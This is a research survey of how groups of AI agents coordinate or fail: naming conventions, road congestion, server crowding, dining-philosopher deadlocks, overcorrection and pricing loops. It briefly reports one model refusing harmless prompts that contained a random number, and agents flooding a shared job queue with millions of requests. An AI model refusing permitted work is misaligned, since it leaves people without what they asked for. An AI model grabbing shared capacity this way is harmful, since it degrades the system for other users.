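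Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents responded to mixed experience. After one round, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched to their partner's letter if theirs had not, regardless of which letter they had played. But an agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents with typical histories chose M 56% of the time, so later partners met M more often and its lead grew. Testing one agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

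### How many it takes to overturn a convention

A committed minority is a set of agents who use a new convention whatever their partners do. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) studied how such a minority affects people. The experiment placed 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants tried to give the same name to a pictured face, earning money if they matched and losing some if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began promoting a different one.

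In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the other members adopted it. The change failed in one group and succeeded in its counterpart, which had one more confederate.

A committed minority of 25% can be enough to change a convention because people judge by a limited number of recent encounters. Centola and colleagues estimated that participants relied on about their last 12. Suppose someone switches once at least seven of those 12 partners have used the new name. If 25% of partners are committed to it, about one in 70 sets of 12 encounters will reach seven by chance. If 15% are, about one in 1,500 will. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely. Longer memories make these chance majorities rarer and raise the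 share needed, although it stayed well below half in the researchers' simulations even with memories of more than 100 encounters.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and results with language models support this. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to convert the rest.

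| Model | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Claude was close to the human figure, and Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any outside pressure. The Llama 3 row is not strictly comparable, because those agents remembered three rounds instead of five and the researchers ran only three trials. Llama 2's 67% is odd, since an agent that follows its recent partners should switch once more than half of them use the other letter. Llama 2 did poorly when Ashery and colleagues asked it to count how often it had played a letter, which may partly explain the high figure.

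These models date from 2023 and 2024, and each group contained copies of a single model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The finding that the percentage depends on the convention is more likely to hold for newer models. An operator who knew which of a model's conventions were weak could overturn them with very few agents. Ashery and colleagues did not test mixed groups like those in the tangram experiment.

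Network structure also affects whether a minority can change a convention. Centola and colleagues used fully connected groups, and Ashery and colleagues drew pairs from the whole population. In a clustered network, a minority of 25% might convert only its own cluster, or be spread too thinly to convert anyone.

### Noisy bots in a colouring game

Stubborn agents are less useful when neighbours need to differ, as when nearby radio transmitters need different channels to avoid interference. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) reports a game of this kind, played by 4,000 people in 230 sessions. Each session had a network of 20 positions, a few with many links and most with few. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could change at any time. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and the group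 won when no two neighbours had the same colour. Each player's bonus of up to $3 shrank over time and disappeared after five minutes.

In most sessions, bots replaced three of the people, and the remaining players were not told. Each bot chose a colour every 1.5 seconds. Some bots always chose the colour least common among their neighbours, keeping their own if it was already the least common. Others followed the same rule but chose a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the three positions with the most links, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random.

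Groups of people alone solved 67% of their networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. Shirado and Christakis report these results for groups with bots, counting unsolved games as 300 seconds:

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Fewest links | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |
| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |

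Groups with bots did significantly better than people alone only when the bots had 10% noise and held the best-connected positions (p = 0.015). These bots cut the median time to a solution by 56% and helped most in networks with few possible solutions.

Noise helps because a group can get stuck where no single player can reduce the number of conflicts by changing colour. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange and one purple neighbour, so either of them would match somebody whichever colour they picked. Ann's purple neighbour, Cat, has only green neighbours. If Cat turned orange, Ann could turn purple, ending the conflict. But Cat has no conflict of her own, so she has no reason to move. A bot in Cat's place would eventually move by chance. In harder cases, the random move has to create a new conflict before the old one can be resolved.

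Too much noise creates conflicts faster than people can resolve them. A bot with 10% noise changes colour at random about every 22 seconds, so three of them produce a random change about every 7 seconds. At 30% noise, the three produce one every 2.5 seconds, while people typically need about 1.5 seconds to react. When bots with 30% noise held the best-connected positions, groups spent less time in deadlocks than people alone but had more conflicts overall. Bots without noise led to fewer conflicts but longer deadlocks.

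The bots also changed how people played. Around well-connected bots without noise, people made fewer choices that increased conflict, so they got stuck more. With 30% noise, even people with few links became erratic. With 10% noise, well-connected people played somewhat more randomly and people at the edges less randomly, and deadlocks became shorter, even between people with no link to a bot. However, the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied participants were with their neighbours, so users might reject the agents that help their group most.

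In another 20 sessions, Shirado and Christakis gave three well-connected positions fixed colours taken from a known solution. Groups solved 90% of these networks, not significantly different from the result with 10% noise. But choosing the colours required knowing a solution for the whole network. In simulations, fixing three colours at random made 62% of networks impossible to solve. A committed minority that does not know the solution can therefore do much more harm in this game than in the naming game.

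The evidence on how much noise works best, and where in the network to place it, is fairly weak. With nine comparisons, a p-value as low as 0.015 would occur by chance about one time in eight, although a test of all the conditions together was also significant (p = 0.024). Groups with very noisy bots in the least-connected positions had the fastest median, 71 seconds, but six of those 20 groups never finished, and the difference from people alone was not significant. In a repeat of the best condition with the bots labelled, games took longer (153 seconds compared with 103). This difference was not significant either, but with 20 sessions on each side, labelling could still have an effect.

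The game also stopped as soon as a group found a solution. In a radio network or a market, noisy agents would keep making random changes after everyone else had settled, breaking up good arrangements as well as bad ones. Designers would presumably want agents to make fewer random changes once conflicts disappear, but an agent that sees only its neighbours cannot tell whether the rest of the network still has conflicts.

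### Wikipedia's bots

Unlike the bots in the colouring game, which responded to their neighbours, many bots in everyday use apply a fixed rule. If two rules clash, each bot can go on undoing the other's work indefinitely. Wikipedia seemed to offer a large example. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined reverts (edits that restore an earlier version of an article) in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over the decade, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart and went back and forth, sometimes for years.

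These averages do not show that bots were more prone to reverting edits, because bots edit far more than people do and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between Wikipedia's language editions. They suggested that it arose from the editions' slightly different naming rules and the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

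Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replicated the study and reached a very different conclusion. Suppose an editor renames the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updates the pages that redirect to it. Seven months later, another editor restores the old name, and a second bot updates the redirects again. The second bot has reverted the first, but both were doing the same job, and some bots that reverted each other this way ran the same code. Similarly, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires.

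Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts using the summaries that bots leave with their edits. In English articles, redirects accounted for 45% of reverts between bots and language links for 49%. Across seven languages, they estimated that about 0.5% of these reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts. The summaries can be wrong (one faulty bot labeled its edits as rescuing sources when it was deleting them), but the researchers also checked samples of the edits. Their account is the more convincing one, because a count of reverts does not distinguish conflicts from cases where one bot takes over another's work.

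The few real conflicts are still instructive:

- Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them. They reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, although their developers had no real disagreement.
- Editors chose a longer name for a category of video games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to change the page that RussBot took its instructions from, so RussBot moved them back.
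- A bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that AnomieBOT then restored. They reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on one page in four days.

None of these bots could learn from another's behaviour, so each conflict lasted until a person noticed it. Wikipedia did have a formal process for handling such conflicts, contrary to what Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested. On the English edition, a committee approves each bot for a specific task, operators have to answer complaints, and administrators can block a malfunctioning bot. Wikipedia's editors had already discovered and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, though the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot took them more than two years.

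The language links stopped causing reverts after 2013, when Wikipedia moved them to a shared database called Wikidata. A bot named Addbot then removed the old links from English articles, undoing 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Addbot's operator had proposed the task in advance and the English edition's committee had approved it, so this was not a real fight between bots, although by a simple count of reverts it was the biggest ever recorded.

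## When similar agents make the same choice

Copies of a language model can settle on a common name within a few rounds because they respond alike to the same experience. This similarity becomes a problem when agents do best by spreading out across resources with limited capacity, such as roads or servers. Each agent may reason sensibly about what the others will do, but if they all reason in the same way, they all choose the same road or server and have to wait.

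### Congestion games and the El Farol problem

In a congestion game, each player chooses among several resources, and the cost of using one depends only on how many players choose it. Suppose N drivers commute on two identical roads, and a road with n drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. A road then takes about 20 minutes when it is nearly empty, 60 when half the drivers use it, and 100 when all of them do. If a share p of the drivers take one road, the mean travel time is

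T = p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 20 + 80[p² + (1 − p)²].

Since p² + (1 − p)² equals 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)², this simplifies to

T = 60 + 160(p − 1/2)².

The mean travel time is lowest, at 60 minutes, when the drivers split evenly. An even split is also a Nash equilibrium, because switching roads would make a driver's trip longer. With 50 drivers, one who switched would be the 26th on the other road and take 61.6 minutes instead of 60.

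Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. For each road, we can add up the travel times it would have with one driver, with two, and so on up to its current number. When a driver switches roads, the combined total for the two roads changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. If drivers switch one at a time, and only when they gain, the total keeps falling until nobody can gain by switching.

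Drivers who all decide at once have no such guarantee. If 30 of 50 drivers are on one road, each of the 30 would gain by switching alone, but if all 30 switch, the other road carries all 50. The equilibrium also doesn't specify which drivers should take which road. There are about 126 trillion ways to divide 50 drivers evenly between two roads, and identical drivers have no basis for choosing among them.

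Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, described the same difficulty using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people each want to go on Thursday night, but only if fewer than 60 go. They decide separately, knowing only how many went in earlier weeks. If they all rely on the same forecast, it will be wrong, because everyone goes when it predicts a quiet night and stays home when it predicts a crowd. In Arthur's simulation, each person had several forecasting rules and used whichever had been most accurate lately. Attendance then fluctuated around 60, because people no longer all expected the same thing. As Arthur recounts in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the problem in 1997 as the Minority Game, in which players win by choosing the less popular of two options.

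### Random choice against identical reasoning

If identical drivers apply the same fixed reasoning to the same information, they all take the same road and spend 100 minutes on it. If each of them tosses a fair coin instead, p varies around 1/2 with a variance of 1/(4N), so the expected travel time is

60 + 160/(4N) = 60 + 40/N.

If each driver tosses a coin to choose a road, the expected trip takes 62 minutes with 20 drivers and 60.8 with 50. For 20 drivers, that is only two minutes longer than with a perfect split, whereas the trip is 40 minutes longer if they all reason identically. The coin tossers ignore everything they know about traffic and don't have to agree on anything, as long as each tosses a separate coin.

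Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a similar result for two players who choose among n options and win only if they choose differently. A player who chooses uniformly at random wins with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the other does. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same instructions always lose. If the players win by matching instead, the copies always win and the random player wins with probability 1/n, so randomness helps only when players need to differ.

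Language models can give different answers to the same question, but their choices vary much less than people's. Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people and 16 models to name a city, a colour, a letter and nine other things. Some could give any valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

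| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models understood the task. When they had to differ, they mostly wrote in their reasoning about choosing something obscure, but copies often chose the same obscure thing. The rate ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, and models that reason at length did better on average. Copies also agreed less often when the researchers told them to write a long list of answers and pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, helped them differ but made them worse at matching. The researchers collected these answers in November 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

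### Two roads and one warning

Agents that commute every day can learn from experience, which might be expected to spread them out. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, which used the two roads described above for 60 simulated days. Chance decided each agent's road on the first day. From then on, each agent chose for itself, knowing its own road and travel time on the last five days. The prompt asked every agent to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. Each of ten groups played under each of four daily broadcasts:

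- **No report:** The agents had only their own experience.
- **Travel times:** The broadcast gave the previous day's time on both roads.
- **Tip:** The broadcast named the road that had been less crowded.
- **Tip and warning:** The broadcast gave the same tip and added that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, which might therefore become congested.

| Broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Median travel time |
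|---|---|---|
| No report | 96% | 96 min |
| Travel times | 69% | 71 min |
| Tip | 54% | 64 min |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 95 min |

The groups with no report and those with the warning did about equally badly, for opposite reasons. Without a report, nearly every agent chose the road that had been emptier the day before, so that road became crowded. In one run, a split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48 the next day. With the warning, nearly every agent avoided the emptier road because it expected the others to rush there, so the other road stayed crowded. The formula gives the same result for p = 0.96 and p = 0.04.

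The crowded state is not an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Any of the 47 could have saved about 69 minutes, but few switched. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to day 100, none of the groups left the crowded state.

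The agents did not correct their choices after either bad or good experiences. In groups of 20 that received the warning, agents switched roads after only 3% of their slow days, but the few that had a fast day on the empty road always went back to the crowded one the next morning. In a sample of 2,750 explanations that agents gave for their choices, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice, but they fit its behaviour.

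The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, warning five agents and giving the rest travel times brought the median down to 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. About 70% of agents with travel times chose the emptier road, compared with 4% of those with the warning. If 30% of agents receive the warning, the share of all agents choosing the emptier road is therefore 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. Giving agents different information divided them more evenly between the roads, although somebody had to decide how many to warn.

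### How the result depends on the model

The warning made agents more likely to avoid the emptier road in nearly every model and setting that Ezaki and colleagues tried, but the time it added varied widely. With the tip alone, only about a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash agents chose that road. The warning cut this share to 13% for both models but added only about 3 minutes for Claude and 5 for Gemini, partly because their choices also became steadier from day to day.

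Reasoning had no consistent effect. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91.5 minutes without reasoning, 70.0 with a low reasoning setting and 74.7 with a medium one. The newer GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning. Without it, Luna did not get stuck on one road, but at its default medium setting it got stuck in all ten runs, averaging 92.4 minutes with the tip alone and 89.5 with the warning. Luna apparently worked out without a warning that others might follow the tip. More reasoning can make the problem worse if every agent reasons one step further and stops at the same point.

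### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play 40 rounds in twelve groups of 20, with a bonus for short travel times. The six groups that received travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and the six that received the tip and warning averaged 61.8, both almost exactly what coin tossing would produce. Comparable groups of GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

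However, people differed in their habits, with some usually taking the emptier road and others usually avoiding it. How often a person took the emptier road in the first half of the game strongly predicted how often they took it in the second half (correlations of 0.73 and 0.81). Habits varied about three times as much as they would have if everyone had chosen at random with the same probability. These differences probably helped the groups stay balanced, much as Arthur's varied forecasting rules did, though the experiment did not test this directly.

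In another 24 groups, people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones.

| Agents and people | People choosing the emptier road | Mean time, people | Mean time, agents | Mean time, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 and 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
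| 15 and 5 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

With ten or more agents, people increasingly learned to take the road that the agents avoided. This also shortened the agents' trips, which averaged about 96 minutes in groups of agents alone, but most of the benefit went to the people. If 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents need 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people need 20 + 80 × 5/20 = 40 minutes. The observed times were close to these. A company that looked only at the group's average of 71 minutes would miss that people who sent an agent took nearly twice as long as people who chose for themselves.

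People could exploit the agents without understanding them. After the game, they estimated the share of AI agents at 63% on average when the true share was 25%, and at 69% when it was 75%. They tended to stay on a road after a fast day and leave it after a slow one, which was enough to find the empty road.

The evidence that the warning caused the crowding is strong for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, because the two runs in each of the ten pairs had the same starting conditions and differed only in the warning. The evidence on how the number of agents affects mixed groups is weaker. Groups that needed more people filled first, so the number of agents was correlated with the order in which participants arrived. The researchers also authorised some of the later sessions after seeing early results. The planned test gave p = 0.0039 for the rise in imbalance as agents replaced people, but it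 treated eight blocks of groups as independent although some shared recruitment periods. Combining related blocks raises the p-value to 0.06 or 0.25, depending on how they are combined. These are the lowest values possible with so few blocks, so they reflect the small sample more than any inconsistency in the data.

The comparisons with all-human and all-agent groups are also imperfect, because the researchers ran those groups at other times and only the people had money at stake. The unequal burden in groups with 15 agents is more certain, because it follows from arithmetic once nearly all the agents take one road.

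### Unused capacity and private numbers

The warned agents acted on a forecast that turned out to be false, but agents can also crowd together when what they learn is true. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, studied 16 agents that each had to get one job processed by one of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A could process six after recovering from a failure, but the status report was two rounds old and still showed A as unavailable.

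The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In one test, the researchers had sent all earlier requests to B, and 12 agents still had jobs to finish. None tried A in 1,152 decisions, whether they had only the basic rules or also a reminder of them. When the researchers added 69 words explaining that A could recover, the share trying it rose to between 1% and 99%, depending on the model and the layout of the status report.

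A second test began with nine unfinished jobs and one round left. The researchers showed every agent a record of a successful request to A. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of completed jobs is

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

The group can complete eight jobs by sending, say, seven requests to A and two to B. If all nine agents choose A, they complete six and leave B idle. This is not an equilibrium either, because each agent has a 6 in 9 chance of success at A but would be certain to succeed if it alone switched to B.

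If each agent independently chooses server A with the best probability, about 0.74, the group completes 7.40 jobs on average. Even if each agent tossed a fair coin, ignoring that A is three times as large, the group would complete 6.37 on average, more than if they all chose A.

None of the five models reached 7.40 completed jobs. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to server A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent 147 of 216 requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not help overall.

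Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, while in another, each received a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so only their distribution among the groups differed.

| Model | No number | Same number for the group | Different number for each agent |
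|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 jobs | 6.00 jobs | 6.17 jobs |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 jobs | 6.00 jobs | 6.00 jobs |

Sol treated the number as a private signal. In a related test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. When agents have different numbers, the few with high ones go to B while the rest go to A, but agents with the same number tend to move together. With a common number, 17 of Sol's 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B and completed only two to four jobs. Sol's agents chose A almost equally often in both conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216), so the gain came entirely from how the choices combined within each group.

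A common number can sometimes help. The shared coin toss works at the narrow bridge because the two drivers have different roles. Sol's agents had no such roles, so a shared signal could only give them all the same instruction.

Giving agents private numbers does not help every model, because Luna and Haiku mostly ignored them. In a separate test, Opus refused to answer 72 of 216 prompts that contained a number. Haiku did better with an explicit rule. When told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, both Haiku and Sol agents obeyed exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because some groups had more agents with low numbers than others. When the rule covered only the low numbers, Luna did worse than with no rule, because many agents the rule did not cover also chose B.

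Crowding onto one server does not always waste capacity. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had two rounds left instead of one, Luna and Haiku lost nothing by favouring A. The models' behaviour also varied between test dates. In the same set-up, Luna's agents chose A between 27% and 52% of the time before seeing the record of success, so the exact completion figures may not hold for long.

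### Deadlock among dining philosophers

Agents that need two resources at once can block each other completely. In the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, no forks remain, and each waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. If each tossed a coin to decide which fork to take first, all five would choose the same side only one time in 16.

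In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to groups of five copies of a language model. At each step, every agent grabbed a fork, released its forks or waited, without knowing what the others were about to do. The researchers compared the results with those of a program that moved at random.

| Agents | Games ending in deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 13% | 0.30 |
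| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 |

The random program deadlocked least, although with 20 or 30 games per model, its lead over GPT-5.2 could be chance. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok deadlocked more often but still served more meals per step, because random players often put down forks they needed.

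Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change | Games ending in deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to consider what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to delay at random before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
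| Instruction on which fork to take first, by seat number | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages probably failed because all the agents announced their plans at once and could not revise them after hearing the others. Assigning the first fork by seat number was the most productive remedy. This fits the finding from the servers that random choice does better than identical choice, and distinct roles do better still. Considering what others would do prevented deadlock nearly as well, but it also kept the warned drivers stuck on one road, so it helps only if it leads agents to act differently from one another.

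Gemini's deadlock rate also fell to 10% in groups of ten. Ten strictly identical agents would deadlock as often as five, so Gemini's choices must have varied somewhat. With that variation, a complete ring of blocked agents becomes less likely as the table grows.

Making agents take turns is another way to break the symmetry. With a fixed order of turns, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random program never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of games, mostly because its agents kept waiting. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) followed up with newer models and shuffled the order of turns in each of five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%.

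Groups could avoid deadlock and still eat little or nothing. Claude's groups ate the most, but averaged only 2.6 meals in up to 25 turns. Groups running on Mistral Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of games but never ate. They still scored 0.83 on the researchers' combined measure, close to Claude's 0.87, because avoiding deadlock earned a large bonus. A developer who monitored a shared system only for deadlocks could miss that it was getting nothing done.

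### Branch names and a flooded queue

Similar failures have appeared in less artificial settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that started building a game in a shared codebase at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch (a separate line of work) the same name, "mvp-game-loop", presumably because it was a sensible choice. Adding each agent's identifier to the name would have avoided the clash.

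Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than this because they will have different histories and makers, but it doesn't estimate how often such clashes occur. Having different makers may only partly prevent them. In the naming tasks, when trying to differ, different models still gave the same answer more than twice as often as people did, and the traffic warning shifted GPT, Claude and Gemini in the same direction. This similarity could also lead trading agents to sell at the same time.

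In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests for each job. The agents' similarity explains why they all adopted the same tactic at once, but it is probably not the whole cause. An agent that sends more requests presumably gets more of its jobs accepted, so even agents that reasoned differently would have had a motive to flood the queue.

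Engineers usually handle overloaded services by having each program wait a random time before retrying. This gives identical programs different timings, as private numbers did for Sol's agents. But an agent that keeps sending requests while the others wait would get ahead, so the remedy works only if all the agents wait or the system limits how often each can send requests.

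## Overreaction to feedback and to each other's prices

The agents in the last section chose among separate roads, servers or forks. Other agents adjust an amount, such as a price or an order for stock, in response to a result that everyone else's adjustments also affect. They can all adjust in the right direction and still overshoot, because each corrects an error that the others are correcting too.

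### Correcting a shared error

Suppose several players each pick a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only how far off their total was. If the group changes its total by s times the error, then

next error = (1 + s) × last error.

The error dies away only if s is between −2 and 0. At s = −1 the group reaches the target in one step. Between −1 and 0 it approaches the target from one side, and between −2 and −1 it overshoots by less each time. At −2 it swings back and forth by the same amount forever, and below −2 the swings grow.

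Three players who each correct the whole error have an s of −3. If their total is 30 too low, each adds 30 and the total becomes 60 too high. Each then subtracts 60, leaving it 120 too low. If each corrects one third of the error, they hit the target at once, but this requires all of them to know that there are three players and to follow the same rule. If four more players who also correct one third join, s becomes −7/3 and the swings grow again. One player could also make the whole correction while the others change nothing, but then the group needs a way to choose that player.

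### People and language models in the guessing game

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, had language models play this game and compared them with people from a 2011 study. Groups had 2 to 17 players, who could not communicate. Each guess had to be between 0 and 50, the target was between 51 and 100, and a game ended after 15 rounds if the group had not solved it. Players learned the size of the error in half the games, and only whether the total was too high or too low in the other half.

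The table shows the share of games solved when players knew the size of the error, with each group's estimated s in brackets. The models reasoned step by step before guessing.

| Players | 2–3 per group | 4–7 per group | 10–17 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% (−0.59) | 64% (−1.05) | 50% (−0.66) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% (−1.02) | 72% (−1.21) | 45% (−1.46) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% (−0.99) | 80% (−1.27) | 30% (−1.69) |
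| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% (−1.53) | 12% (−1.92) | 0% (−1.80) |
| Llama 3.3 | 48% (−1.86) | 4% (−1.87) | 5% (−1.63) |

The two DeepSeek models did at least as well as people except in large groups, while Gemini and Llama did much worse. Averaged over all conditions, including some without step-by-step reasoning, people corrected too little (s = −0.767) and models corrected too much (s = −1.386).

But both averages are well inside the stable range. A group that starts 30 away from the target would get within 1 of it after three corrections with the human average, or four with the model average. Something else must explain why so many groups ran out of rounds.

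Part of the answer is that the average hides the worst cases. With an s of −1.9, a group that starts 30 away is still about 7 away in the fifteenth round. The estimates may also understate how strongly the models reacted, because guesses could not go below 0 or above 50. If three players with a target of 60 each try to correct the whole error, they soon hit these limits, and their total swings between 0 and 150. A line fitted to those swings has a slope of exactly −2, although the players are reacting strongly enough for an s of −3. When large groups of Gemini or Llama agents failed, their final totals were off by an average of 147 and 129 respectively, which supports this explanation.

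Other groups got close to the target but did not always reach it. Without step-by-step reasoning, small groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents had an s of −0.74, yet failed in 30% of games, ending an average of 1.2 away from the target. If two identical players are 1 short and both add 1, they are 1 over, and if both then subtract 1, they are 1 short again. They need symmetry breaking, some way for exactly one of them to move.

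Differences between players help only if they lead to complementary roles, and mixing models did not produce such roles. Small groups that combined different models solved only 14% of games when they knew the size of the error, compared with 41% to 71% for groups of a single model under the same kind of prompt. When the mixed groups failed, they ended an average of 1.5 away from the target.

People did take on such roles. As a group got closer to the target, fewer of its members changed their guesses, especially in larger groups. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. The share who did so rose from 4% in small groups to 19% in large ones. No model kept the same guess for a whole game, and most kept changing their guesses at a high rate until the end.

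People also improved with practice, needing an average of 0.57 fewer rounds with each successive game in which they were told the size of the error. Most models showed no clear change, and Gemini with step-by-step reasoning needed 0.89 more rounds with each game. Being told the size of the error helped people but often hurt the models. In groups of four to seven, Llama solved 76% of games when told only the direction of the error and 4% when told the size, possibly because each player tried to correct the whole error.

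Maini and colleagues found that telling agents to develop a distinct role and showing them the group's total did not help consistently. Training helped more. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason. Its chance of keeping a guess rose from near zero to nearly 100% over the course of training, but groups often did best with versions from partway through. This is because players who always keep their guesses never correct the error. If each of three players instead makes the whole correction with probability 1/3 and otherwise keeps its guess, exactly one of them moves in an average of 4 rounds out of 9, which solves the game.

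All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The study did not test groups that mix people with AI agents. It suggests that the models' overreaction might complement human caution, but a mixed group could also overcorrect. If one AI agent that corrects the whole error joins a group of people who together correct 0.767 of it, s becomes −1.767, and the error shrinks by only 23% per round instead of 77%. With two such agents, the error grows unless the people adapt.

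### Two booksellers on Amazon

Sellers who set prices by looking at each other's prices create a similar loop. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen found two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on sale at Amazon for about $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Used copies cost as little as $35.54. Eisen followed the prices and worked out both sellers' rules, as recounted in the AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

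0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

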